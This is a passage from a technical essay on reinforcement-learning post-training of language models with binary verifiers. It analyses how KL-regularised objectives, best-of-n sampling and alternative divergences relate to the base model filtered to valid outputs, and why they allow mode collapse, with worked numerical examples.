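|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0 | 18 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, hard | 12 | 96 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
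| Counting legs | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |

With one attempt, colouring a graph with 20 vertices looks like a new ability. With 4,096 attempts the base model solves 90 per cent of the same problems, so for most of them the solutions were already there in the tail of its distribution. Filtering could produce this sort of gain, since it takes any prompt with a valid output to a validity rate of 1. (Wu and colleagues first repaired the base model's formatting, for example by converting its fractions, so that merely learning the expected format would count for less.)

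The losses are harder to reconcile with p*. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues prove that moving from the base model towards p* multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, which is at least 1, so it cannot lower pass@k on any question. A policy that matched p* would have lost none of the 175 questions, so on leg counting ProRL moved away from p*, at least on the questions it lost. *Anchored Policy Optimization* offers a plausible mechanism: as a valid alternative becomes rarer, the policy samples it less often, until the training signal can no longer restore it.

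Some of those losses may not be real, though. Wu and colleagues warn that even rare false acceptances matter when a model gets thousands of attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 93 per cent of the problems within 8,192 attempts, and ProRL's first version solved 83 per cent. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would almost certainly find the right one in that many attempts. A trained model that guesses less would therefore appear to have lost problems that its base model had solved only by guessing.

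How tightly the base model limits the trained model also depends on the training method and the domain. ProRL argues that prolonged training extends what a model can solve, especially where the base model had little practice. Tajwar and colleagues' gains in pass@k over the base model support this. Wu and colleagues themselves found that a model can gain solutions through simple supervised training on written solutions. They compared this method with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same base model and problems. With 256 attempts per question, supervised training matched or beat the base model on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO fell below it on four. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the base model solved 63 per cent, the supervised model 67 and the DAPO model 55. With a single attempt per Minerva question, however, the DAPO model solved 41 per cent and the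 supervised model 36.

Unlike training on written solutions, filtering the base model to get p* cannot teach a model outputs that it would practically never have sampled. Someone who wants such outputs has to train the base model to produce them first, or rely on practice with easier prompts carrying over to harder ones.

### Changing the target

Defenders of p* can accept much of this. Kruszewski and colleagues start from an explicit target, which can be inspected and revised, and then look for ways to train towards it. If the verifier accepts lucky guesses, a stricter verifier gives a different p*. If the base model lacks a method, supervised training gives a different base model to filter. If the proportions are wrong, one can multiply a(y) by any positive weight before filtering.

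GX-Chen and colleagues, who also treat KL-control as matching a distribution, similarly conclude that researchers should design that distribution deliberately. Sinha and colleagues propose another replacement, in which training divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. For a binary reward, the target is then a uniform distribution over valid outcomes, and a KL penalty pulls the result partway back towards the base model.

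The identity for KL(q ‖ a) shows how much any such change increases the KL divergence from the base model, provided the policy stays fully valid. Suppose 90% of the base model's valid outputs give the answer 1 and the rest give 2. A target that balances the two answers but keeps the base model's wording for each has a divergence 0.51 nats higher than that of p*. If 99% of the valid outputs give 1, the difference is 1.61 nats. Either increase is probably acceptable for a user who asked for a fair choice.

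## How a vanishing KL penalty selects the filtered distribution

KL-control, the usual training objective, does not mention p*. It scores a policy q by

J_β(q) = μ_q − β KL(q ‖ a)

where μ_q is the validity rate of q. For every β above zero, exactly one policy has the highest score, and this policy approaches p* as β shrinks. With a binary reward, we can write down both the policy and its distance from p*.

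### The tilted distribution

Start from the base model, multiply the probability of each output by exp(v(y)/β), and rescale:

p_β(y) = a(y) exp(v(y)/β) / Z_β, where Z_β = Σ a(y) exp(v(y)/β)

The result is the tilted distribution, which multiplies the base model's probability by e^(1/β) for valid outputs and by 1 for invalid ones, then normalizes. The normalizing constant is Z_β = A₀ + A₁e^(1/β), where A₁ is the probability that the base model produces a valid output and A₀ = 1 − A₁ is the probability that it produces an invalid one.

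To compare an arbitrary policy q with p_β, take the logarithm of the definition:

log p_β(y) = log a(y) + v(y)/β − log Z_β

Subtracting this from log q(y) and averaging over samples from q gives

KL(q ‖ p_β) = KL(q ‖ a) − μ_q/β + log Z_β

Multiplying by −β and rearranging then gives

J_β(q) = β [log Z_β − KL(q ‖ p_β)]

On the right, q appears only inside the KL divergence, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to p_β. The unique best policy is p_β, with a score of β log Z_β. Any other policy scores lower by β KL(q ‖ p_β), which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls its regret. If a network can represent only some policies, then by the same identity the best of those is the one with the smallest reverse KL to p_β. The derivation does not require a binary reward.

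A training run follows this objective only if its gradient includes the whole penalty. An early token affects which tokens come later, so its update has to account for the penalty on those later tokens. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* that penalising each token only for its own departure from the reference model generally omits part of the gradient. A run that does this is not guaranteed to move toward p_β.

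### How fast it converges

All valid outputs get the same factor, so p_β keeps the base model's proportions among them. It also keeps the proportions among invalid outputs. If p⁻ is the base model conditioned on being invalid, then

p_β = μ_β p* + (1 − μ_β) p⁻, where μ_β = A₁e^(1/β) / (A₀ + A₁e^(1/β))

So β controls only the validity rate μ_β. As β goes to zero, e^(1/β) grows without bound, μ_β goes to 1, and the probability of every output approaches its value under p*.

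The same formula gives the distances. Compared with p*, p_β gives less probability to every valid output and more to every invalid one, so the total variation distance is just the probability that p_β puts on invalid outputs:

TV(p*, p_β) = 1 − μ_β = A₀ / (A₀ + A₁e^(1/β))

For the forward KL, the ratio p*(y)/p_β(y) is 1/μ_β for every valid y, so averaging its logarithm over p* changes nothing:

KL(p* ‖ p_β) = log(1/μ_β) = log(1 + (A₀/A₁)e^(−1/β))

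For small β, both are close to (A₀/A₁)e^(−1/β). Kruszewski and colleagues had already proved convergence in total variation, and Dymetman added the result for forward KL. (The reverse KL from p_β to p* is infinite at every positive β, since p_β still produces invalid outputs.) In the five-output example, where A₁ is 0.5, the numbers are:

| β | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ and y₅, each | Total variation from p* | Forward KL from p* |
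|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.269 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.388 | 0.317 | 0.060 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| p* | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a model with one adjustable score per output, adding 1/β to the score of every valid output turns the base model into p_β.

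Partial credit slows the convergence. If a program that passes nine of ten tests earns 0.9, the probability of a perfect program relative to that one rises by a factor of only e^(0.1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.1. Dymetman shows that for any bounded reward whose maximum some output attains, the limit as β goes to zero is the base model conditioned on the top score. But in this example β has to be ten times smaller to separate perfect programs from nearly perfect ones as sharply as a binary reward would.

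### Approaching zero is different from setting β to zero

At β = 0, every fully valid policy scores 1 and p* has no advantage. At any positive β, the identity for KL(q ‖ a) gives a fully valid policy q the score

J_β(q) = 1 − β log(1/A₁) − β KL(q ‖ p*)

so p* beats q by β KL(q ‖ p*). The margin shrinks to zero along with β, but p* stays ahead all the way. A developer who removes the penalty loses this preference completely, whereas one who keeps a tiny penalty still has an objective with a unique best policy close to p*.

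Rivals that sometimes produce invalid outputs are harder to rank. For these,

J_β(p*) − J_β(q) = (1 − μ_q) − β [log(1/A₁) − KL(q ‖ a)]

If q is at least as far from the base model as p* is, p* scores higher at every β. If q is closer, p* scores higher only when β is below (1 − μ_q) / (log(1/A₁) − KL(q ‖ a)). As β falls in the five-output example, p* overtakes the base model at β ≈ 0.72, the policy in the table's β = 0.5 row at about 0.33, and the policy in the β = 0.1 row at about 0.09.

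No β is small enough to put p* ahead of all rivals at once, because p_β is always ahead of it, by

J_β(p_β) − J_β(p*) = β KL(p* ‖ p_β) = β log(1 + (A₀/A₁)e^(−1/β))

In the five-output example this is 0.31 at β = 1 and about 0.0000045 at β = 0.1. A corollary in Dymetman's paper says that for sufficiently small β, p* "is preferred over any π ≠ p*". This is true if π is fixed first and β is then made small enough for that π, which is all the corollary's argument supports. No single β works for every π, since that would contradict the paper's result that p_β is the unique maximiser.

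The reason a little invalidity always pays lies in the cost of the last few points of validity. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, studied models that learn a new task while keeping an old one, and proved that when the two tasks' outputs don't overlap, the KL divergence splits exactly into a part for the overall proportions and a part for each group. Applied to valid and invalid outputs, their result implies that the cheapest policy with validity rate μ is the mixture of p* and p⁻ in those proportions. Its KL divergence from the base model is

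κ(μ) = μ log(μ/A₁) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/A₀)

When A₁ is 0.5, reaching 90 per cent validity requires a KL divergence of 0.37 nats, and the last ten points add another 0.33. The slope of κ is log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(A₁/A₀), which grows without bound as μ approaches 1. Reward increases one-for-one with validity and the penalty increases at β times this slope, so the penalty starts to grow faster than the reward at some point short of full validity.

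### What a given β asks for

The optimum is where the slope of κ equals 1/β, which gives

log(μ_β/(1 − μ_β)) = log(A₁/A₀) + 1/β

The quantity log(μ/(1 − μ)) is the log-odds of being valid. KL-control raises the base model's log-odds by 1/β, which multiplies its odds by e^(1/β). *Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, uses the same identity for binary rewards. We can also choose a target validity rate and solve for β. Minimising KL divergence from the base model at a fixed expected reward selects the same tilted distributions as maximising J_β, so Wu and colleagues treat the two as one problem.

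Dymetman argues that developers should think in terms of the target rate, because the meaning of β depends so heavily on the base model:

| Base validity rate A₁ | β that targets 90% validity | Optimal validity at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | infinite | 99.9995% |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 99.995% |
| 0.1 | 0.228 | 99.96% |
| 0.01 | 0.147 | 99.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.062 | 2.2% |

A base model that is already right 90 per cent of the time meets the target without training, so the penalty can be infinite. The last column matters more in practice, since training runs normally use one β for all prompts. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy is almost always right on a prompt with A₁ = 0.01 but fails 98 per cent of the time on a prompt with A₁ = 0.000001. On the second prompt, it is about 21,500 times as likely to succeed as the base model, but its total variation distance from p* is still 0.98. Halving β to 0.05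 would raise its validity rate on that prompt to 99.8 per cent.

Whether β is small enough for KL-control to target p* therefore depends on the prompt. The base model's log-odds of producing a valid output for that prompt must be well above −1/β.

Setting β separately for each prompt requires an estimate of A₁. Dymetman suggests running the verifier on a batch of base-model samples to get one. The estimate can be rough because only its logarithm enters the formula. If A₁ is 0.01 and the trainer estimates it at 0.02, a β chosen for 90 per cent validity gives about 82 per cent. But for a prompt that the base model solves once in a million attempts, even a rough estimate takes millions of samples.

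Some methods periodically replace the base model in the KL penalty with the current policy, which lowers the effective β. Bai and colleagues do this, and they note that each round multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/β) before rescaling. If every round reached its optimum, the factors would compound, and K rounds at β would end exactly at p_(β/K). Ten rounds at β = 1 would match a single round at β = 0.1, so the policy could approach p* without a small β. Real rounds stop short of the optimum, and any distortion among the valid outputs becomes part of the next reference model, after which nothing in the objective pulls the policy back towards the original proportions.

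GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for a binary reward. This widens the gap between the rewards for valid and invalid outputs from 1 to at least 2. With the statistics computed exactly, β = 0.1 in GRPO therefore tilts the base model at least as strongly as β = 0.05 in plain KL-control. The tilt gets stronger as the policy's validity rate moves away from one half. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) derived the optimal policy for each round of GRPO with a binary reward and found that the success rate follows a recurrence that converges to a fixed point above the base model's rate. The fixed point depends on the base model's rate and on β.

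### Reaching the same distributions by sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. With a binary verifier there are many ties, so suppose that the sampler returns the first valid output, or the first output of all if none is valid. When at least one draw is valid, the result is a sample from p*, as in rejection sampling. When none is, the result is a sample from p⁻. The probability that all n draws fail is A₀ⁿ, so the sampler's distribution is

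(1 − A₀ⁿ) p* + A₀ⁿ p⁻

This is a tilted distribution, with the β that makes μ_β equal to 1 − A₀ⁿ. For A₁ = 0.1 and n = 22, the validity rate is 90.2 per cent and the matching β is 0.227. Drawing 22 samples per answer gives exactly the target policy of KL-control at that β, and no policy with the same validity rate is closer to the base model.

Researchers had commonly used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In one of the paper's examples, the base model has two equally likely outputs, with rewards of 1 and 0. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit. With A₁ = 0.1 and n = 22, the formula gives 2.14 nats,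 but the true value is 1.76. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9, although the divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3.

For hard prompts, β can be translated into a number of attempts. When A₁ is so small that n draws would rarely contain a valid output, best-of-n multiplies the odds of success by about n. Training to the optimum multiplies them by e^(1/β), so the two match when n is about e^(1/β). On the prompt with A₁ = 0.000001, training to the optimum at β = 0.1 would improve the odds about as much as taking the best of 22,000 attempts.

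The exact match depends on the reward having only two values. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the samples, while the tilted distribution also depends on how far apart their rewards are. For rewards without ties, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives an output's best-of-n probability as its base-model probability multiplied by nFⁿ⁻¹, where F is the share of base-model outputs that score no higher. This matches an exponential tilt only if the reward is a linear function of log F. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, in which best-of-n stays clearly short of the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n reaches about 50.

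### Would another penalty select the same policy?

Many measures of distance between distributions have the form

D_f(q ‖ a) = Σ a(y) f(q(y)/a(y))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. These are the f-divergences. KL(q ‖ a) comes from f(t) = t log t and KL(a ‖ q) from f(t) = −log t.

Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence usually leaves the limit unchanged. Suppose we merge all valid outputs into one outcome and all invalid outputs into another. By the data-processing inequality, merging outcomes cannot increase an f-divergence, so a policy with validity rate μ satisfies

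D_f(q ‖ a) ≥ A₁ f(μ/A₁) + A₀ f((1 − μ)/A₀)

If f is strictly convex, equality holds only when q(y)/a(y) is constant among the valid outputs and constant among the invalid ones. So for any such f, the policy with the smallest penalty at each validity rate is again the mixture of p* and p⁻. As β shrinks, the penalty on any fixed mixture becomes negligible, so the optimal validity rate approaches 1 and the optimal policy approaches p*.

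The same conclusion follows from explicit solutions. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) derives the optimum for penalties that keep every probability above zero, and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) extends the result to penalties that can set probabilities to zero. In both cases, the optimum multiplies each base probability by a factor that depends only on the output's reward. Valid outputs all have the same reward, so they keep their proportions from the base model.

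What changes is how much probability remains on invalid outputs at a given β. For KL(a ‖ q), the penalty in the opposite direction, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) lists a factor of the form 1/(1 − (r − λ)/β), where r is the reward and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a binary reward, the optimal validity rate is the positive solution of μ² − (1 − β)μ − βA₁ = 0. For small β this leaves about βA₀ on invalid outputs, which shrinks in proportion to β, whereas under the usual penalty the remainder shrinks exponentially in 1/β. Pearson's divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², gives a rate of A₁ + A₁A₀/(2β), capped at 1. It reaches p* exactly, without any limit, as soon as β is at most A₁/2. At β = 0.1 the optimal validity rates are:

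| Penalty | A₁ = 0.5 | A₁ = 0.01 | A₁ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q ‖ a), the usual one | 99.995% | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| KL(a ‖ q) | 95.2% | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| Pearson | 100% | 6% | 0.0006% |

KL(a ‖ q) converges slowly but does far better on the hardest prompt. It averages over the base model's outputs, almost all of which are invalid here, so making a one-in-a-million output common barely changes the penalty. Most of the penalty comes from scaling down the invalid outputs. Under the usual penalty, a policy with 90 per cent validity on that prompt would incur a penalty of about 1.2, more than its reward of 0.9.

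With a binary reward, all strictly convex f-divergences give mixtures of p* and p⁻, and the choice among them only changes which β gives which mixture. For general rewards, penalising KL(a ‖ q) leads to a different family of target distributions from the usual penalty, as GX-Chen and colleagues stress. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticises the standard focus on reverse KL, and Dymetman reports that its alternatives improved both pass@1 and pass@k. With a binary reward, these divergences all have the same ideal target in the limit of small β, so such a gain has to come from working at a positive β or from how training moves towards the target.

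If f is not strictly convex, the penalty may not single out p*. Total variation, for example, is an f-divergence with f(t) = |t − 1|/2, which is made of two straight pieces. In the five-output example, p* and (0.60, 0.22, 0.18, 0, 0), which moves all the invalid probability onto y₁, are both at a total variation distance of 0.5 from the base model. A total variation penalty is therefore the same for both policies and does not fully break the tie.

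Penalties outside this family can select other policies altogether. The usual penalty has two parts, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows:

−KL(q ‖ a) = H(q) + Σ q(y) log a(y)

where H(q) is the entropy of q. An entropy bonus keeps only the first part. On a finite set of outputs, this is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, which is why its limit is uniform over the valid outputs. (With infinitely many valid outputs, no uniform distribution exists.) The uniform distribution is also a very weak starting point for text. If one text in 10⁴⁰ is valid, the weight on the entropy bonus has to fall below about 0.011 before even half of the optimal policy's outputs are valid.

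The same paper concludes that a KL-regularised optimum cannot collapse, because it gives every output some probability. But full support does not rule out collapse, since the optimum also keeps any lopsided preference the base model has among valid outputs.

Penalising the squared distance, Σ (q(y) − a(y))², gives a third limit. The closest fully valid policy then adds the same amount to every valid output, instead of multiplying by the same factor. In the five-output example, the invalid probability of 0.5 splits into three equal parts and the policy is (0.267, 0.387, 0.347, 0, 0). In general, the policy is a mixture of p* with weight A₁ and the uniform distribution over valid outputs with weight A₀. For a language model on a hard prompt, A₁ is small, so the mixture is close to the uniform distribution, with its junk text. KL and its relatives are suitable here because they compare probabilities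 by their ratios.

### Sequences of decisions

So far a policy has made only one choice, a complete output. In many reinforcement learning problems, an agent makes a series of choices, each of which earns a reward and leads to a new state. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) studies such problems with a KL penalty in every state, which pulls the policy towards a reference policy. The weight of the penalty is the temperature, τ.

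When there are finitely many states and actions, they prove that the optimal policy converges as τ goes to zero. The limit is the policy with the smallest expected total penalty among policies that maximise the reward, with later penalties discounted. For a language model, the states are unfinished texts and the actions are tokens. Without discounting, the expected penalties on individual tokens add up to the KL divergence between the distributions over complete outputs, so the limit is p* again.

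Jhaveri and colleagues also propose a method called temperature decoupling, which reaches a different limit. The agent computes each action's value at a low temperature σ, then chooses actions at a higher temperature τ, with σ/τ going to zero as both shrink. The resulting policy converges to what they call the optimality-filtered reference policy, which removes the actions in each state that cannot lead to the best possible result and rescales the reference probabilities of the rest. If the reference policy is uniform, the limit gives all optimal actions in a state equal probability.

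Text generation shows why the two limits differ. Let c be the probability that the base model ends with a valid output after choosing the token t. At a low temperature σ, the value of choosing t is approximately 1 + σ log c. The second term is the cost of the future departures from the base model that validity will require. An agent acting at temperature τ divides this value by τ and exponentiates, so it chooses t with probability proportional to

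a(t) · c^(σ/τ)

When σ = τ, the factor is c, and we recover the next-token rule for p*. As σ/τ goes to zero, the factor approaches 1 for every token that leaves any chance of success, so the rule approaches the token-wise filter. In the two-token example, p* starts with A 90 per cent of the time. Decoupling with σ = τ² lowers this to about 55 per cent at τ = 0.1, and it approaches the filter's 50 per cent as τ goes to zero.

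Jhaveri and colleagues describe their limit as, in a sense, the most diverse optimal policy. They compared the ordinary and decoupled methods on a problem with three states, two actions and a uniform reference policy, using σ = τ². In the starting state, both actions were optimal. As the temperature fell, the ordinary method collapsed onto one of them, while the decoupled method ended up choosing them equally often. The policies agreed in the other two states. They explain that the ordinary method's limiting policy is less varied in one state so that it can act more uniformly on average over the states it goes on to visit.

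Keeping varied actions in every state is a reasonable goal for an agent that may have to act from any state. The ordinary limit is better for generating text because it mostly avoids openings that the model can rarely finish well.

The general theory is also less precise than the binary case. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the decoupled policy converges but give no rate, so we can't calculate in advance how low the temperature must be. With continuous actions, whether a useful limit exists depends on the reference policy. In one of their examples, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns a reward only for exactly ½. A uniform reference policy picks ½ with probability zero, and so does every policy at a finite KL divergence from it, so the optimal policy earns no reward at any positive temperature. Here A₁ = 0, and the filtered distribution is undefined. A language model with full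 support avoids this problem on any prompt that has a valid output.

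## Why reverse KL gives the filtered distribution so little pull

The optimum of KL-control, p_β, can get arbitrarily close to p* in total variation distance and in forward KL, KL(p* ‖ p_β). In the five-output example at β = 0.1, both are about 0.00005. The reverse KL, KL(p_β ‖ p*), is infinite at every β above zero. Dymetman makes this asymmetry central to an explanation of mode collapse, but the infinite reverse KL is harmless by itself. The weakness is instead that, at small β, KL-control barely penalizes dividing probability among the valid outputs in the wrong proportions.

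### Where the infinity comes from

At β = 0.1, p_β gives the invalid output y₄ a probability of about 0.00002, and p* gives it zero. In the reverse KL, y₄ contributes 0.00002 × log(0.00002/0), which is infinite. In the forward KL, it contributes 0 × log(0/0.00002), which counts as zero. The valid outputs contribute finite amounts in both directions, because p_β gives each of them μ_β times its probability under p*. Only y₄ and y₅ make the reverse KL infinite, and together they appear about 45 times in a million samples.

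KL(π ‖ p*) is infinite for every policy π with full support, however π distributes probability among the valid outputs. A trainer therefore cannot use this divergence to choose between the base model, a nearly collapsed policy and p_β at a tiny β.

Smoothing the target keeps the reverse KL finite. *MaD-RL* (2026), which trains language models to match given distributions, does this in its reverse-KL experiments with sharply peaked targets. A natural way to smooth p* is to mix in a little of p⁻, the base model conditioned on being invalid. The mixture (1 − ε)p* + εp⁻ is the tilted distribution whose validity rate is 1 − ε, so KL-control already fits the policy to a smoothed version of p*, and β sets the amount of smoothing. An invalid sample then adds roughly 1/β to the reverse KL, which is finite for every β > 0.

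### The penalty and the fit

KL divergence has two roles here, which the literature often confuses. It is the penalty that keeps the policy close to the base model, and it is also the divergence that training minimises to fit the policy to its target. With the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ a), both are reverse KL, because maximising J_β is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ p_β).

Reversing the penalty does not reverse the fit. With KL(a ‖ π) as the penalty, the gradient of the objective is

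Σ [π(y)v(y) + βa(y)] ∇ log π(y)

A forward-KL fit to a fixed target h would follow the gradient Σ h(y) ∇ log π(y). To match the training gradient, h would have to be proportional to π(y)v(y) + βa(y), which changes whenever the policy does. More generally, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that for arbitrary rewards, no target defined independently of the policy makes the training gradient a forward-KL gradient. The policy learns partly from its own valid samples and partly from the base model's samples, including the wrong ones. A policy that has lost a method can therefore recover it only from the base model's samples, which have weight β.

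Li and colleagues argue that the mode-seeking nature of the usual penalty "theoretically forces the policy to converge on a single high-probability solution". That cannot be true of the optimum, which keeps the base model's proportions among valid outputs. Their method also changes more than the penalty. It sorts prompts by how often the base model solves them, and trains on the hard ones with reward alone and no KL term. On prompts the base model almost always solves, it drops the reward and, in one version, minimises a forward KL from the base model to the policy, using stored correct answers from the base model. The base model is already close to p* on these easy prompts, at a total variation distance of 1 − A₁, so the method comes close to fitting the policy to p* by forward KL there. Its gains in pass@k are therefore better evidence for changing how the policy is fitted to p* than for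 changing the penalty.

Comparisons that change only the penalty give less reason to prefer forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with each penalty and got better results with reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept the model's entropy too high. GX-Chen and colleagues found that neither direction preserved diversity well with ordinary rewards.

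Developers can also easily apply a different penalty from the one they intended. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that differentiating an estimate of the KL divergence usually doesn't give the gradient of the divergence itself. If a program averages log(π/a) over the policy's samples and differentiates that average while treating the samples as fixed, it gets the average of ∇ log π, whose expected value is zero, so the penalty has no effect on average. GRPO uses the estimate a/π − log(a/π) − 1 for each token. The derivative of this estimate, averaged over fresh samples of the next token, is −Σ a ∇ log π, which is the gradient of the forward KL from the base model's next-token distribution to the policy's. GX-Chen and colleagues note that developers who meant to penalise reverse KL may therefore have penalised forward KL instead.

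Reusing samples from an older policy adds another error. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) corrects it by multiplying each term by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older one's, and differentiating through that ratio too. The rest of this section assumes that the trainer actually maximises J_β.

### What the objective charges for collapse

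To see how much J_β cares about the proportions among valid outputs, we can split the penalty into separate charges. Let π⁺ be the policy conditioned on validity and π⁻ the policy conditioned on invalidity. For a valid output,

π(y)/a(y) = (μ/A₁) · (π⁺(y)/p*(y))

and for an invalid one, the ratio is ((1 − μ)/A₀) · (π⁻(y)/p⁻(y)). Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and averaging over the policy's samples gives

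KL(π ‖ a) = κ(μ) + μ KL(π⁺ ‖ p*) + (1 − μ) KL(π⁻ ‖ p⁻)

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. The first term, κ(μ), is the minimum KL divergence for a validity rate of μ, as before, and equals the KL divergence between the two validity rates, μ and A₁. The objective is therefore

J_β(π) = μ − β [κ(μ) + μ KL(π⁺ ‖ p*) + (1 − μ) KL(π⁻ ‖ p⁻)]

So p* enters the objective through a reverse KL that compares it with only the valid part of the policy. This term is finite even for a policy that has collapsed onto a single output, as long as p* gives that output some probability. The term has weight βμ, while validity has weight 1, so the objective trades reward for closeness to p* at a rate of β per nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

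A fully collapsed policy has KL(π⁺ ‖ p*) = log(1/p*(y)), where y is the only valid output it produces. Suppose this is 50 nats, about right for a 200-token solution in which the average token has a log-probability of −0.25. At β = 0.001, collapsing onto that solution lowers the objective by at most 0.05, in units of reward. The change in κ(μ) is normally too small to matter, so the policy gains overall from collapsing if that raises validity by more than about five percentage points. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used setting. In their Lean experiments, Kruszewski and colleagues ran two comparison methods at 0.001, four with no penalty, and one at 0.1, which they labelled high.

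Collapse onto a single text is an extreme case, though, and for long outputs it can be expensive. A policy can instead settle on one method of solution and still vary the wording as the base model does. If S is the set of valid outputs that use the method, this policy is p* conditioned on S, and its divergence from p* is log(1/p*(S)), however long the outputs are. For a fully valid policy, the costs in reward compared with p* are:

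| Policy always produces | KL from p* | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method used by 10% of valid outputs | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.0023 |
| A method used by 1% of valid outputs | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.046 | 0.0046 |
| One text of 200 tokens | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| One text of 10,000 tokens | 2,500 | 250 | 25 | 2.5 |

Validity can rise by at most 1, so even at β = 0.001 the penalty rules out the last policy. But at the same β, a policy that drops the methods behind 99 per cent of the valid outputs loses less than 0.005 in reward, which a gain of half a percentage point in validity would offset. A penalty can therefore keep the wording of long answers varied but have almost no effect on the variety of methods.

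One remedy is a larger β, but it reduces validity on hard prompts. At β = 0.3, the optimal policy is valid 97 per cent of the time if the base model succeeds half the time, but only 22 per cent of the time if the base model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters and compared them with a method that replays correct solutions found during training. The largest penalty did better than replay on a task called PantryPlan, where two correct answers were different solutions 93 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent with replay, and pass@8 was 0.83 against 0.80. On another task, MathIR, two correct answers differed only 10 per cent of the time with the same penalty, against 4 per cent with replay, and pass@8 was much lower, at 0.21 against 0.82.

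### How weak the pull is during training

The low price also shows up in the gradient. In a model with one adjustable score per output, the gradient of J_β with respect to the score of a valid output y is

π(y) · [(1 − μ) + β(KL(π ‖ a) − log(π(y)/a(y)))]

The term 1 − μ shifts probability from invalid outputs to valid ones, regardless of how far the policy has moved from the base model's proportions. Only the β term moves the policy back toward those proportions. If an output's log-ratio to the base model is 5 nats below the average, then at β = 0.001 the correction is 0.005. The reward term is larger than this until the policy fails less than once in 200 attempts. Kruszewski and colleagues make the more general point that as β shrinks, the expected reward dominates the gradient of the reverse KL.

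Once the policy has nearly collapsed, the factor π(y) makes recovery even slower. Suppose the five-output policy has probability 0.9999 on y₁ and 0.0001 on y₂, with a negligible amount elsewhere. At β = 0.001, the bracket for y₂ is about 0.01, so the gradient on its score is about one millionth. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would take millions of steps to raise that score by 1.

Minimising the forward KL from p* gives a gradient of p*(y) − π(y) on each score, which for y₂ is 0.44. Part of the difference from the gradient of J_β comes from scale, since J_β is β times a reverse KL. But after dividing by β, the reverse-KL gradient on y₂ is still only 0.001, or 440 times smaller than the forward-KL one. The forward-KL gradient is largest on outputs whose probability under the policy has fallen furthest below p*. The reverse-KL gradient on each output is scaled by π(y), so it is small for outputs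 the policy rarely produces.

### When the policy further from p* scores higher

Dymetman compares four policies in the five-output example. One is p* itself, and another is the point mass on y₁. The third, a near-copy of p*, keeps the right proportions among valid outputs but puts 0.07 of its probability on invalid ones. The fourth is a lopsided policy, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), which mostly produces y₃. Their scores at two values of β follow from their validity rates and KL divergences:

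| Policy | Validity rate | Total variation from p* | KL from base model | J_β at β = 0.1 | J_β at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p* | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Near-copy of p* | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided policy | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Point mass on y₁ | 1 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

At β = 0.1, policies closer to p* rank higher. Below β ≈ 0.064, the lopsided policy ranks above the near-copy because its extra five percentage points of validity outweigh the penalty on its extra 0.78 nats of divergence. Below β ≈ 0.019, the point mass on y₁ ranks above both, even though y₁ is the base model's least likely valid output.

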